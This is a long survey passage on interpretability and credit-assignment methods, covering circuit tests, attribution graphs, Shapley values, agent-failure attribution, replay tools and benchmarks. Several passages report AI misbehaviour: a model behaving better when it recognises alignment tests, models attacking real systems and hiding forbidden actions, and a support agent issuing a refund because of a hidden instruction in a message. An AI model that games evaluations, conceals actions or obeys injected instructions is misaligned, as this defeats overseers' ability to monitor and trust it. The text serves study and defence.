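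*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes a deeper difficulty. A swap test needs a map that reads the algorithm's variables from the network's activations, and an unrestricted map can compute those variables itself. Suppose L still contains x, y and z separately. A powerful enough map can read all three, add x and y, and write back whatever activation produces the right output, so the test finds S in a network that never computed it. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under reasonable assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm. In an experiment, their maps reached 100% accuracy on indirect object identification in language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

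Most researchers allow only linear maps, which can rotate and rescale activations but can't do much computation of their own. This keeps the map from producing a match by doing the algorithm's computation itself. But when a linear test fails, either the algorithm is wrong or the network stores the variable nonlinearly, and the test can't show which.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a statistical problem. A quantity is identifiable if enough data could determine its value. When a circuit is not identifiable, testing more prompts only makes the researcher more confident in one of several equally good answers. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "active" regions because the usual analysis did not correct for making thousands of comparisons.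 Méloux and colleagues point out that many interpretability methods also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend treating an explanation as an estimate, stating its uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives.

A pragmatic reply is that an explanation needn't be unique, just as a repairer with two accurate wiring diagrams of a radio can use either. On this view, an account is good enough if it predicts the model's behaviour, including after the interventions someone plans to make. The reply works for a user who will stay inside the tested range. It is weaker for an auditor who wants to know whether a model refused a request because it detected harm or because it detected a test, since the two accounts agree on the tested prompts but predict different behaviour outside them.

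A network with two inputs and four possible questions is arguably an extreme case, because a language model's behaviour on thousands of varied prompts rules out far more circuits. But nobody can list all the circuits of a large model, so nobody knows how many remain. A researcher should look for a rival circuit or algorithm that passes the same tests, find an input or intervention for which the two predict different results, and try it on the model. The random-weights check for trained patching directions is also useful here.

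### Rebuilding every part from its explanation

Gauderis and colleagues use the name compositional faithfulness for their requirement that someone can reconstruct each component from its explanation:

d(f, f̂) ≤ ε for every component f

Here f̂ is the component rebuilt from the explanation, d measures how far apart two components are, and ε is the tolerance. For the dog counter, a programmer who had read only "filter keeps the black dogs" would write a function that does this, and the tester would compare its output with the real "filter" component's output. The explained system consists of the rebuilt components, connected in the same way as the originals.

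More than one explanation can meet the condition, because researchers can divide the same network into parts in different ways. Preferring the simplest explanation narrows the choice, but what counts as simple depends on who has to understand it.

If every part is rebuilt exactly, the whole is exact too. With a tolerance, errors can grow on the way through, because each component receives a slightly wrong input from the one before. Suppose the parts form a chain, each rebuilt part adds an error of at most δ, and each real component magnifies a difference in its input by at most K. The largest possible error after n parts is

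eₙ = K·eₙ₋₁ + δ = δ(Kⁿ − 1)/(K − 1)

(for K = 1, it is simply nδ). With δ = 0.01 and K = 1.2, the bound is 0.01 after one part, 0.022 after two and about 0.26 after ten. The magnification matters more than the number of parts:

| Magnification K | Bound after 10 parts | Bound after 20 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1.2 | 0.26 | 1.87 |
| 1.5 | 1.13 | 66.5 |

To guarantee a total error below 0.05 over ten parts with K = 1.2, each part would need an error below 0.002. These figures are for the worst case, and real errors often partly cancel, so a tester should also run the rebuilt parts together and measure the total error. The calculation also assumes that each part stays within 0.01 on the inputs it receives in the rebuilt chain. Those inputs are slightly wrong, and a description tested only on correct inputs may be less accurate on them.

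### Features that interact

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) applies the same kind of recursion to a real language model. It builds on work on compact proofs, in which researchers judge an explanation by whether it helps them prove something about the model. Running a model on every example in a dataset proves how well it does there, but that proof is as long as possible. Someone who understands the mechanism should be able to prove nearly as good a bound in fewer steps. Researchers had written such proofs by hand for toy models, and the 2026 study investigates how much of such a proof a set of learned features can supply.

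Its features come from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features to reconstruct activations at many layers. In the proof, each layer magnifies the error from the previous layer and adds new error from treating the features separately. The new error arises because a neuron responds to the features' combined input. Suppose a neuron outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, and that one feature contributes 3 and another −2. Taken separately, the features give outputs of 3 and 0, but together they give 1, so the sum of the separate outputs is wrong by 2 even if the description of each feature is exact.

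The study measures this interaction by how much all features other than the strongest contribute to a neuron. In a small model trained to write children's stories, the strongest feature supplied only 30% of the total contribution on average. Adding a penalty for interactions during training raised that share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality, or to 92% with a 25% larger reconstruction error. With a moderate penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of what the full set of features recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty.

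That 63% is a share of the crosscoder's own reconstruction, which is itself imperfect. In one layer, a stronger penalty halved its fidelity. In ordinary use, fidelity fell from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last. The study could prove an informative bound for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model, where the errors grew too large.

Bushnaq (2024) had warned about this in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*. A single autoencoder already reduces a model's performance a lot, as with GPT-4, and a circuit made of features needs autoencoders at several layers at once, which could reduce it further. He also thought that papers made the damage look smaller than it was by reporting it on a linear scale. Raising the loss from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes much more training than raising it from 4.5 to 5.0.

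### Whether understandable parts make an understandable whole

Sceptics go further and argue that understanding does not carry over from parts to wholes at all. An engineer can understand transistors, the processor made from them, the compiler and the code that trains a neural network, and still have no idea what the trained network is doing. So hiring thousands of people to label slightly larger parts may not help explain the whole system.

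Others answer that people already understand enormous systems made of simple parts, such as chip factories and the Linux operating system. Those systems stay understandable because their builders kept the connections between parts few and well defined. So the disagreement is largely about these connections. Nobody designed them in a trained network, and the crosscoder results suggest that its learned features interact a good deal unless they are trained not to.

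Two recent studies argue that the parts are clearer than most researchers had assumed. One of them, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, contends that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. In a well-known image network, a car feature had seemed to be spread across unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it, but Cammarata found that no later neuron read that combination. After improvements to the network's architecture, with no change in its size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job when their positive and negative activations are counted separately, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs.

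These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata accepts that they depend on what counts as "one thing" and on how many weak activations the reader includes. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and eventually "do it yourself". Whether that counts as one thing is partly a matter of taste, and the tests used to score labels would probably penalise any short description of it.

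Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to the output and tested their ideas by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by what activates it, the neuron seems to mix unrelated concepts, but it has the same effect in both cases.

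It usually took changes to many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. So a model may recall a fact using many neurons that can each be interpreted. An account of the whole then has to explain how dozens of them together produce one answer. Labels for the neurons are a starting point, but circuit tests are still needed to show how the neurons work together.

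### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs are the most ambitious attempt so far to give such an account of a large language model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which starts by training a set of features to replace the model's MLP layers. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. Swapping them in produces a replacement model. For an 18-layer test model, the largest replacement model chose the same next word as the original about half the time.

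A replacement that disagrees with the original half of the time is not much of an explanation, so the method patches it for one prompt at a time:

1. Run the original model on the prompt, and record which earlier tokens each attention head draws on.
2. Run the replacement with those attention patterns fixed.
3. At every layer and token, add an error term equal to the difference between what the features produced and what the original layer produced.
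4. Draw a graph in which the points are active features, input tokens, error terms and possible outputs, and each line shows how much one point contributes to another.
5. Remove the points and lines that contribute little, and group related features under one label.

The error terms make the patched replacement's output exactly match the original's on that prompt, and would do so even if every feature were useless, so the match is no evidence that the features explain anything. The quality of the explanation depends on how much of the influence on the output comes from features and how much from error terms, which have no description and no inputs to trace. If a fifth of the influence at each of three successive stages comes from error terms, only 0.8³, or 51%, of the influence can be traced through all three.

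In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas leading to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When Anthropic's researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California in the original model, its answer changed to "Sacramento". That experiment is much stronger evidence than the graph, because the explanation correctly predicted a specific new answer.

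In another graph, for the sum 36 + 59, one path estimated the size of the answer and another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they produced 95. When asked how it did the sum, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1. This explanation was plausible and its arithmetic was correct, but it didn't match the paths in the graph.

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. Even in those cases, the published findings captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Readers who see only the published examples should keep the other three quarters in mind. Because the method fixes the attention patterns, a graph can show that a head moved information from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence but not why the head attended to "Dallas". Each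 graph also describes only one prompt, so a claim that the model generally finds capitals this way needs evidence from many prompts and interventions, just as a claim about a single feature does.

### Why two laboratories stopped aiming for a complete account

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in December 2025, explains why the team no longer aims to reverse-engineer whole networks. Several of its reasons also affect circuit tests. Features can be spread over many layers. Autoencoders leave a significant error that "shows no signs of going away". Networks compensate for an ablation, so interventions rarely produce clean results. Modern models sample long answers, hold conversations and call other software, so the algorithm to be explained extends well beyond one pass through the network.

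The team also regretted how it had measured progress. It had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity in autoencoders, without knowing how small the error had to be for the features to be useful. Some of its expectations failed when it turned to practical tasks. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built on a few autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Autoencoders were still useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for.

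Google DeepMind now recommends choosing a concrete task that shows whether an idea works, and trying the simplest method first. Its main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had stopped misbehaving in alignment tests because it had become better at recognising them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction associated with being tested, using a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it, the rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. They didn't need a full account of the model, but they did need to show that the direction affected test recognition and not something else, which interventions and controls can check.

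A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that this way of choosing research discourages the open-ended curiosity behind most scientific breakthroughs, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have named a practical use for their work in advance. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from small, practical steps. Google DeepMind did not rule out that the older programme of complete reverse-engineering would work with more time, but wanted people to judge it by results on tasks, like any other approach.

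Anthropic made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now focuses on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's first reasons for the change concern how models behave. They increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Claude and other systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so investigators need to find out what led to each incident. A complete account of a model had also proved difficult.

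Methods that translate activations into text, such as the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, have proved more practical for this work, even though they don't divide the model into parts. Anthropic has begun to build monitors with such tools and runs them on its deployed models, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

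## Finding which component caused an outcome

When a system fails, the person repairing it wants to know which component was responsible. The question concerns one outcome, such as a mislabelled picture or a refund that an agent should not have issued, so a general account of what each component does is not enough. The obvious test, leave-one-out, changes one component at a time to see whether the outcome changes, but it misleads when components overlap.

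### Two checkers and one error

Suppose a team of agents writes a budget report. The drafting agent gets a total wrong, and either of two checkers would catch the error. Let v(S) be 1 if the checkers in the set S catch the error when only they are working, and 0 otherwise. Then v is 0 with no checkers and 1 with one or both. Removing one checker leaves v at 1, so leave-one-out gives each checker zero credit, even though the report would be wrong if both were removed.

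The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, handles this better. It adds the components one at a time, credits each with the change it makes on joining, and averages over every possible order. If checker 1 joins first, it raises v from 0 to 1 and checker 2 adds nothing. In the other order, checker 2 gets all the credit. Each therefore receives one half. For n components, the formula is

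φᵢ = Σ_C [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

The sum covers every set C that excludes component i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which the members of C, and no other components, join before i. The components' values always add up to the difference between the outcome with all the components and the outcome with none.

Now suppose both checkers miss the error. Correcting either one would have prevented the failure, so changing them one at a time gives each full blame, which adds up to two failures when there was only one. The Shapley values are again one half each.

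| Case | Changing one checker at a time | Shapley value | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either checker would catch the error | 0 each | ½ each | −1 |
| Both checkers miss the error | 1 each | ½ each | +1 |

The two rows have equal Shapley values but differ in a way that matters for the repair. In the top row, the team can lose one checker but not both, while in the bottom row, fixing either mistake is enough. For the bottom row, v(S) is 1 if the report fails when only the mistakes in S remain. The interaction, v(both) − v(1) − v(2) + v(none), differs between the two rows. Anyone who reports Shapley values should also report large interactions.

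Exact Shapley values require an outcome for every possible set of components. There are 1,024 sets for ten components and about 10⁴³ for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, so researchers have to sample or simplify.

### Removing random sets from a network

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, introduced a method called COAR, for component attribution via regression. One of their tests used an image classifier with 22,720 filters, which are small pattern detectors. For each picture, they did the following:

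1. Ablate a random 5% of the filters and record the logit margin between the correct label and the strongest wrong one.
2. Repeat this 100,000 times with different random sets.
3. Fit a linear model in which the margin is a constant b plus a weight wᵢ for every filter left on.

Each filter's weight estimates how much that filter adds to the margin. On new random sets of the same size, the predicted margins had an average correlation of 0.65 with the real ones, which accounts for about 42% of the variation. Predictions from leave-one-out had an average correlation of 0.34. When Shah and colleagues ablated 10% of the filters, the correlation fell from 0.65 to 0.48.

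The researchers also used the weights to repair mistakes. The classifier had labelled a picture of a ballpoint pen "keyboard", and ablating three filters corrected the label without changing the average margin on other pictures. They then put a blue square on half of the airplane pictures used to train a second network, which tended to label any picture with the square an airplane. Ablating 25 filters raised its accuracy on pictures with the square from 37% to 84%. This is good evidence that the method found the parts responsible, because the researchers had introduced the fault themselves.

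COAR only partly solves the checker problem. If each checker is ablated independently in a fraction p of the trials, its fitted weight is p, because it makes a difference only when the other is ablated. Ablating 5% of components therefore gives each checker a weight of 0.05, close to the zero from leave-one-out. Ablating half raises the weight to the Shapley value of 0.5, but a network missing half its components may no longer do the task at all.

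*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method, which assumes that a skill depends on only a few attention heads and that their effects add up. These assumptions let it find those heads with up to 50 times fewer evaluations than removing heads one by one. Ablating as few as five heads cut performance on the chosen skill by up to 60% and left unrelated tasks largely intact. Keeping those heads and removing most of the others gave poor results, so the method finds heads that a skill needs but not a complete circuit. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies the same approach to written reasoning steps, removing steps and fitting a model to the effects.

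*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does not assume that components' effects add up. It fits decision trees to the results of removing components at random, then uses the trees to identify which combinations matter. On a question-answering task, it removed more attention heads from a Llama model than an additive method did.

*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns a ranking of components instead. Each training step picks a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-ranked components, replaces the rest with activations from a contrasting prompt, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the original answer. The method leads a public benchmark for locating circuits, with a score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. Arora and colleagues also used it to find which weight changes during training had taught a Llama model to refuse requests. Restoring 1%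 of the weights to their earlier values removed the refusals and kept the model's other abilities. The changes to those weights were therefore necessary for the refusals, but restoring a different 1% might work as well.

The two-checker problem also occurs inside GPT-2 small, in the circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the three main name-mover heads lowers the correct name's lead of 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. They prove that a dormant backup can look identical to a useless component on every measurement of the intact model. Their method therefore measures each head's effect with the main heads present and again with them removed, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows after the removal. A randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen non-backup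 head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups, so the researcher has to know the main heads before starting.

### Reading the log of a team of agents

In a team of language-model agents, the components are the agents and the steps they take, and the log is mostly in ordinary language. The easiest way to find a fault is to give the log to another model, called the judge, and ask it which step went wrong.

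*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark for finding which agent caused a failure, with 184 labelled failures from 127 agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours marking the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive error, defined as the earliest step whose correction would turn the failure into a success. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial labels and settled those by discussion.

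Showing GPT-4o the whole log at once was the best method for naming the agent, and it was right 53.5% of the time. Showing it the log one step at a time was the best method for naming the step, but it was right 14.2% of the time, compared with about 11.6% for random guessing. On logs of more than 90 steps, every method's accuracy at naming the step was close to zero. The judges' answers were more useful in aggregate. In the one hand-built system, every method correctly identified the agent that made the most decisive errors, which may be enough to tell a developer where to start.

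Scores have since improved. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer judges in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on short logs, which average about nine steps, and on longer logs from the hand-built system. The GPT-4o results are for runs in which the judge was also given the right answer to the task.

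| Judge | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o, whole log | 54.3 | 12.5 | 55.2 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 35.2 | 25.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

The percentages for the newer models imply test sets of 63 short logs and 28 long ones. One long log therefore changes a score by 3.6 points, so the differences between these models are weak evidence that one is better than another. Their improvement over GPT-4o is much larger.

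More elaborate ways of reading a log also help. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a model map how errors might spread through a log, then predict how the run would have ended if particular steps had been corrected. Average step-level accuracy across six models was 44.8% on short logs and 20.7% on long ones, compared with 32.3% and 16.7% for the best earlier method. No agent reran the corrected steps, so the predicted ending is still only a model's judgment.

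An example from Wang and colleagues shows why the choice of decisive error can be debatable. A team had to find the missing character in a program. At step 8 a web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions, at step 9 the coordinator passed them on, and at step 12 an assistant made up a solution from them. Wang and colleagues count step 12 as the decisive error because correcting it would help most, but an engineer might reasonably fix the browsing agent first. The Who&When labels involve the same kind of judgement, since the experts worked from the logs and did not replay the runs with a step corrected.

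### What a judge model represents about the failing step

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether judges that answer badly still encode the right information. They took seven small open models, recorded each model's activation at the end of every step in a log, and trained a linear classifier to pick out the failing step. On short logs, the classifiers were right 37% to 48% of the time, while the same models, given the best prompts, were right 11% to 24% of the time. On long logs, the classifiers were right 18% to 29% of the time and the prompted models 4% to 18%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models encode which step failed, but their answers don't reflect it.

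The comparison does not fully support that conclusion. Only the classifiers were trained on labelled failures, so they could have learned that failures tend to occur at certain points in a run or in the work of certain agents. Training the same classifier on only each step's position, length and agent would show how much of the score such patterns explain.

Zheng and colleagues found attention heads that usually attended to the failing step and took a vote among them. They then intervened by adding the winning step to the output of the heads that write the answer. Accuracy on short logs rose to between 22% and 38%, and every model improved on its best prompt. This shows that the heads' vote is useful, but not that the model had already worked out the failing step and failed to report it, because adding a good vote from any source would improve the answer.

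### Replaying the run

A developer can test a suspected step by changing it and running the agents again. *Causal Agent Replay* is a tool for this by Jaineet Shah, who was not involved in COAR. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, treats a run as a causal model. At each step k, the agent has a state sₖ (everything it can see), chooses an action aₖ with some randomness, and receives a result oₖ. A scoring rule then gives the finished run an outcome between 0 and 1. To test step k, the tool does the following:

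1. Restore the exact state sₖ and keep all earlier steps as they were.
2. Have the same model choose the action at step k again.
3. Let the agent continue from there to the end, and score the outcome.
4. Repeat many times, and compare the share of bad outcomes with what happened in the original run.

The repeats are necessary because the model may choose differently each time, so one rerun could succeed or fail by luck. The tool reports a confidence interval for each effect. It can also force a particular action, replace the result of a tool call, edit the history or switch to another model.

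Resampling one step makes every later step vary too. Suppose a customer-support agent receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. After reading it, the agent decides 40% of the time to issue the refund, and it always carries out its decision.

| Step resampled | Later steps that also vary | Bad outcomes in reruns |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | 2, 3 and 4 | 40% |
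| 2. Decide to refund | 3 and 4 | 40% |
| 3. Issue the refund | 4 | 100% |
| 4. Write a confirmation | None | 100% |

Looking up the order appears as important as deciding to refund only because restarting there gives the agent another chance to decide. Shah therefore blames the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Here that is step 2, the last point where choosing again could still have made the run succeed.

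This rule's answer can depend on the number of reruns. If the agent cancelled the refund while writing 5% of its confirmations, 20 reruns would probably miss the effect, but 1,000 would detect it and shift the blame to step 4. Resampling also misses consistent mistakes. If the agent followed the hidden instruction every time, resampling step 2 would never change the outcome, so the tester would have to force the right action instead.

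When steps cause a failure together, the tool estimates each step's Shapley value by holding some steps as they were and resampling the rest. Shah tested this on an artificial model whose outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong. The total effect was 0.91. This equals 1 − q², where q is the chance that a resampled step goes wrong, so q must be 0.3. The probability of a bad outcome is therefore 0.3 with one step held and 0.09 with neither held. Each step's exact Shapley value is ½[(0.3 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.3)] = 0.455, and the tool estimated 0.44 and 0.45. Resampling one step at a time would give effects of 0.91 and 0.7, which add up to far more than the total.

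This confirms that the estimator works when the answer is known, but it doesn't show how often the tool finds the right step in real agent runs. Shah's demonstrations used simulated tools because rerunning a real refund step would issue more refunds. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) ranks replay above log reading as evidence of cause, but notes that a text log cannot restore hidden states, irreversible actions or outside services that have since changed. Replay can also require many model calls, about 127,500 to test every step of a 50-step run with 100 reruns per step.

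### The case for using a single run

In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) object to rerunning a system without one of its agents, both because of the cost and because removing an agent changes what every later agent reads. The later agents can then end up doing different work, in which case comparing the two runs no longer explains the original.

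They instead trace each scored statement in the final output back through the log to the messages that supported it. In one example, agent B supplies key evidence, agent C rewrites it, and agent E uses B's original to write the answer. The trace produces two sets of agents that could support the answer, {B, E} and {B, C, E}. The larger set is redundant because B and E are enough, so B and E get half each and C gets nothing.

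In a medical question-answering system with three agents, this method took 85.7% fewer model calls than computing Shapley values from reruns, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.814. Jiang and colleagues prove that the methods agree exactly when the order of the agents doesn't matter and every contribution is visible. They also found agents that contributed little to the answer but could do a lot of damage by failing, so an agent's credit for an answer is a poor guide to how much harm its failure could cause.

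A single log can show which components contributed to an answer, but finding an unused backup requires an intervention. If both checkers report the error, the trace contains two independent sources of support, and each gets half the credit. If checker 2 reports nothing because checker 1 has already fixed the total, the log contains no sign that checker 2 would have caught the error, so checker 2 gets no credit. The backup role of the dormant heads in GPT-2 small would not appear in a single log for the same reason.

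The trace also relies on a language model to decide which messages supported which statements. Jiang and colleagues accept that this decision has no single correct answer, although different models gave similar credit in their tests. Replay is better when the tester can restore the run safely and needs to know what to fix.

### When the parts' own accounts conflict

In *Accountability Layers* (2023), Gilpin argued that explaining one subsystem is not enough when a machine made of many parts fails. Gilpin represented such a machine as a hierarchy of subsystems that can each explain what they did. The subsystems communicate in a shared symbolic language, which lets a person or program compare their explanations.

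Suppose a self-driving car hits a crate. The camera system's account is "plastic bag ahead", the laser scanner's is "solid object ahead", and the planner's is "kept driving because the camera system reported a bag". The first two accounts contradict each other, and an investigator can check them against the recorded images and measurements, or against the crate itself.

The planner's account is a claim about its own decision, so it needs a different test. The investigator can replay the moment in a simulator, replace "plastic bag" with "solid object" in the camera system's report, and see whether the planner brakes. If it does, the planner failed to brake because of the report, as its account implies. If it doesn't, the account is false or incomplete, and correcting the camera system alone would not have prevented the crash.

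Two subsystems trained on the same data can make the same mistake, so agreement between their accounts is weaker evidence than it seems. Subsystems may also disagree about what one told the other. If a drafting agent reports sending the right total and a checker reports receiving a wrong one, a message log kept by separate software can settle the matter when their accounts cannot.

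## Trying the checks on systems whose workings are known

A check on an explanation can be wrong. In an ordinary trained network, nobody knows the true explanation, so when a description scores 0.9, researchers can't tell whether the description is good or the method gives nearly everything a high score. They therefore try their methods on networks whose workings they designed, and on networks where there should be nothing to find.

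### Networks built around a known answer

The surest way to know what a network computes is to write the program first. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released in 2023, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. One such program outputs, at each position, the share of tokens so far that are "x". Given "x a c x", the compiled network first marks each x as 1 and every other token as 0, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.5. The researcher knows which layer makes the marks and which head averages them, so a method that attributes either step to a different component is wrong.

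Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. Each variable has its own direction, most weights are zero, and unused components do nothing. A method can therefore succeed on them and still fail on networks whose features overlap.

InterpBench (Gupta and colleagues, 2024) is more realistic because its networks learn their weights by training. The training uses the swap test for algorithms and penalises the network whenever its output after a swap differs from the intended program's. It also swaps components outside the intended circuit and penalises any effect on the output. The resulting weights look more like an ordinary network's, but the networks are small, and nothing in the training encourages backup components like those in GPT-2 small. InterpBench is also a partly circular test of methods based on swaps, because the training used swaps to create the circuit.

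Researchers can also plant features without building a network that does a task. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations, each the sum of about 20 directions from a list of 3,200 random ones in a 100-dimensional space. They trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on these activations, giving each the right dictionary size and number of active features.

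| Planted features | Variance explained | Recovered by TopK | Recovered by the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally common | about 67% (other three) | 99.9% | almost none |
| Some far rarer than others | 71% | 43% | 7–9% |

TopK keeps a fixed number of features active on every input. It succeeded in the first row, so the task was possible, but another autoencoder found only 3 of the 3,200 directions while still reconstructing the activations fairly well. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. In the second row, which is closer to real text, the autoencoders found almost exclusively the most common features. This setting also favours autoencoders because it assumes that activations are sums of a few separate directions, so a failure here is more informative than a success.

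A researcher can also plant a behaviour in a full-sized model, as Anthropic did for its auditing benchmark. This is the most realistic option, but the researcher knows what the model learned without knowing which components produce the behaviour.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025 to let researchers compare methods on the same tasks. It covers the sentences about Mary and John, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Part of the test data is private and includes names that do not appear in the public data.

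In MIB's circuit track, a method ranks a model's connections by importance, and the benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2% and so on up to 50% to form circuits of increasing size. A circuit's faithfulness is its preference for the right answer as a share of the full model's, with both measured relative to a fully ablated model. To summarize the results across sizes, MIB reports CPR, the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size (higher is better), and CMD, the area between that curve and 1 (lower is better).

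CPR and CMD can disagree, because a circuit that leaves out components that reduce the model's support for the right answer can favor that answer more strongly than the full model does. Suppose one method's circuits have faithfulness 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 at four equally weighted sizes, and another's have 0.4, 1.8, 2.2 and 1.2. The first method has a CPR of 0.925 and a CMD of 0.075. The second has a better CPR, 1.4, but its CMD is 0.7, so its circuits describe the model much less accurately.

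*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a public contest on MIB. The table gives some of the results for the Mary and John task. The first column gives the AUC for ranking true connections above false ones in an InterpBench model, the only model in this track with a known circuit. A random ranking should have an AUC of about 0.5.

| Method | AUC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2 small | CPR, GPT-2 small |
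|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | – |
| EAP, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| EAP, matched inputs | 0.73 | 0.03 | 1.20 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 1.85 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 1.82 |
| Hybrid ensemble | – | 0.03 | 2.43 |
| Stable-edge selection | – | 0.02 | 1.89 |

Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, for all connections at once. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between two inputs. The hybrid ensemble averages four methods. Stable-edge selection drops connections whose estimated effect changes sign between samples of the data. A circuit cannot have both a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03, so the two columns must describe different circuits chosen from the same method's scores.

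The ensemble had the best CPR on all three combinations of model and task where it was entered, though on multiple-choice questions its lead was only 1.19 to 1.16. Stable-edge selection usually had the best CMD or came close, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama its score of 0.45 was worse than plain EAP's 0.09. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner. Many methods' CMD scores are now so close to zero that the differences are hard to interpret. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), for instance, presents a different kind of method that roughly ties with EAP and EAP-IG.

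The column for the known circuit is more worrying because plain EAP with average values finds the true connections better than EAP-IG on inputs, even though plain EAP has one of the worst CMDs and EAP-IG has a nearly perfect one. These are different models, and one known circuit is very little evidence, but the comparison does not support using CMD to judge whether a method has found the right connections.

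The latest results have the same problem with CPR. Matryoshka attribution leads on this measure, but *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) found that most of its lead comes from overshoot, the part of the faithfulness curve above 1. The paper's own untuned method did better on CMD and worse on CPR.

Rankings also depend on circuit size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared EAP-IG with ACDC, an older method that tests connections by removing them one at a time. At the circuit sizes ACDC chose, EAP-IG's circuits kept 2% to 15% of the accuracy of the four larger models tested, while ACDC's kept 79% to 99%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many connections to be comparably faithful.

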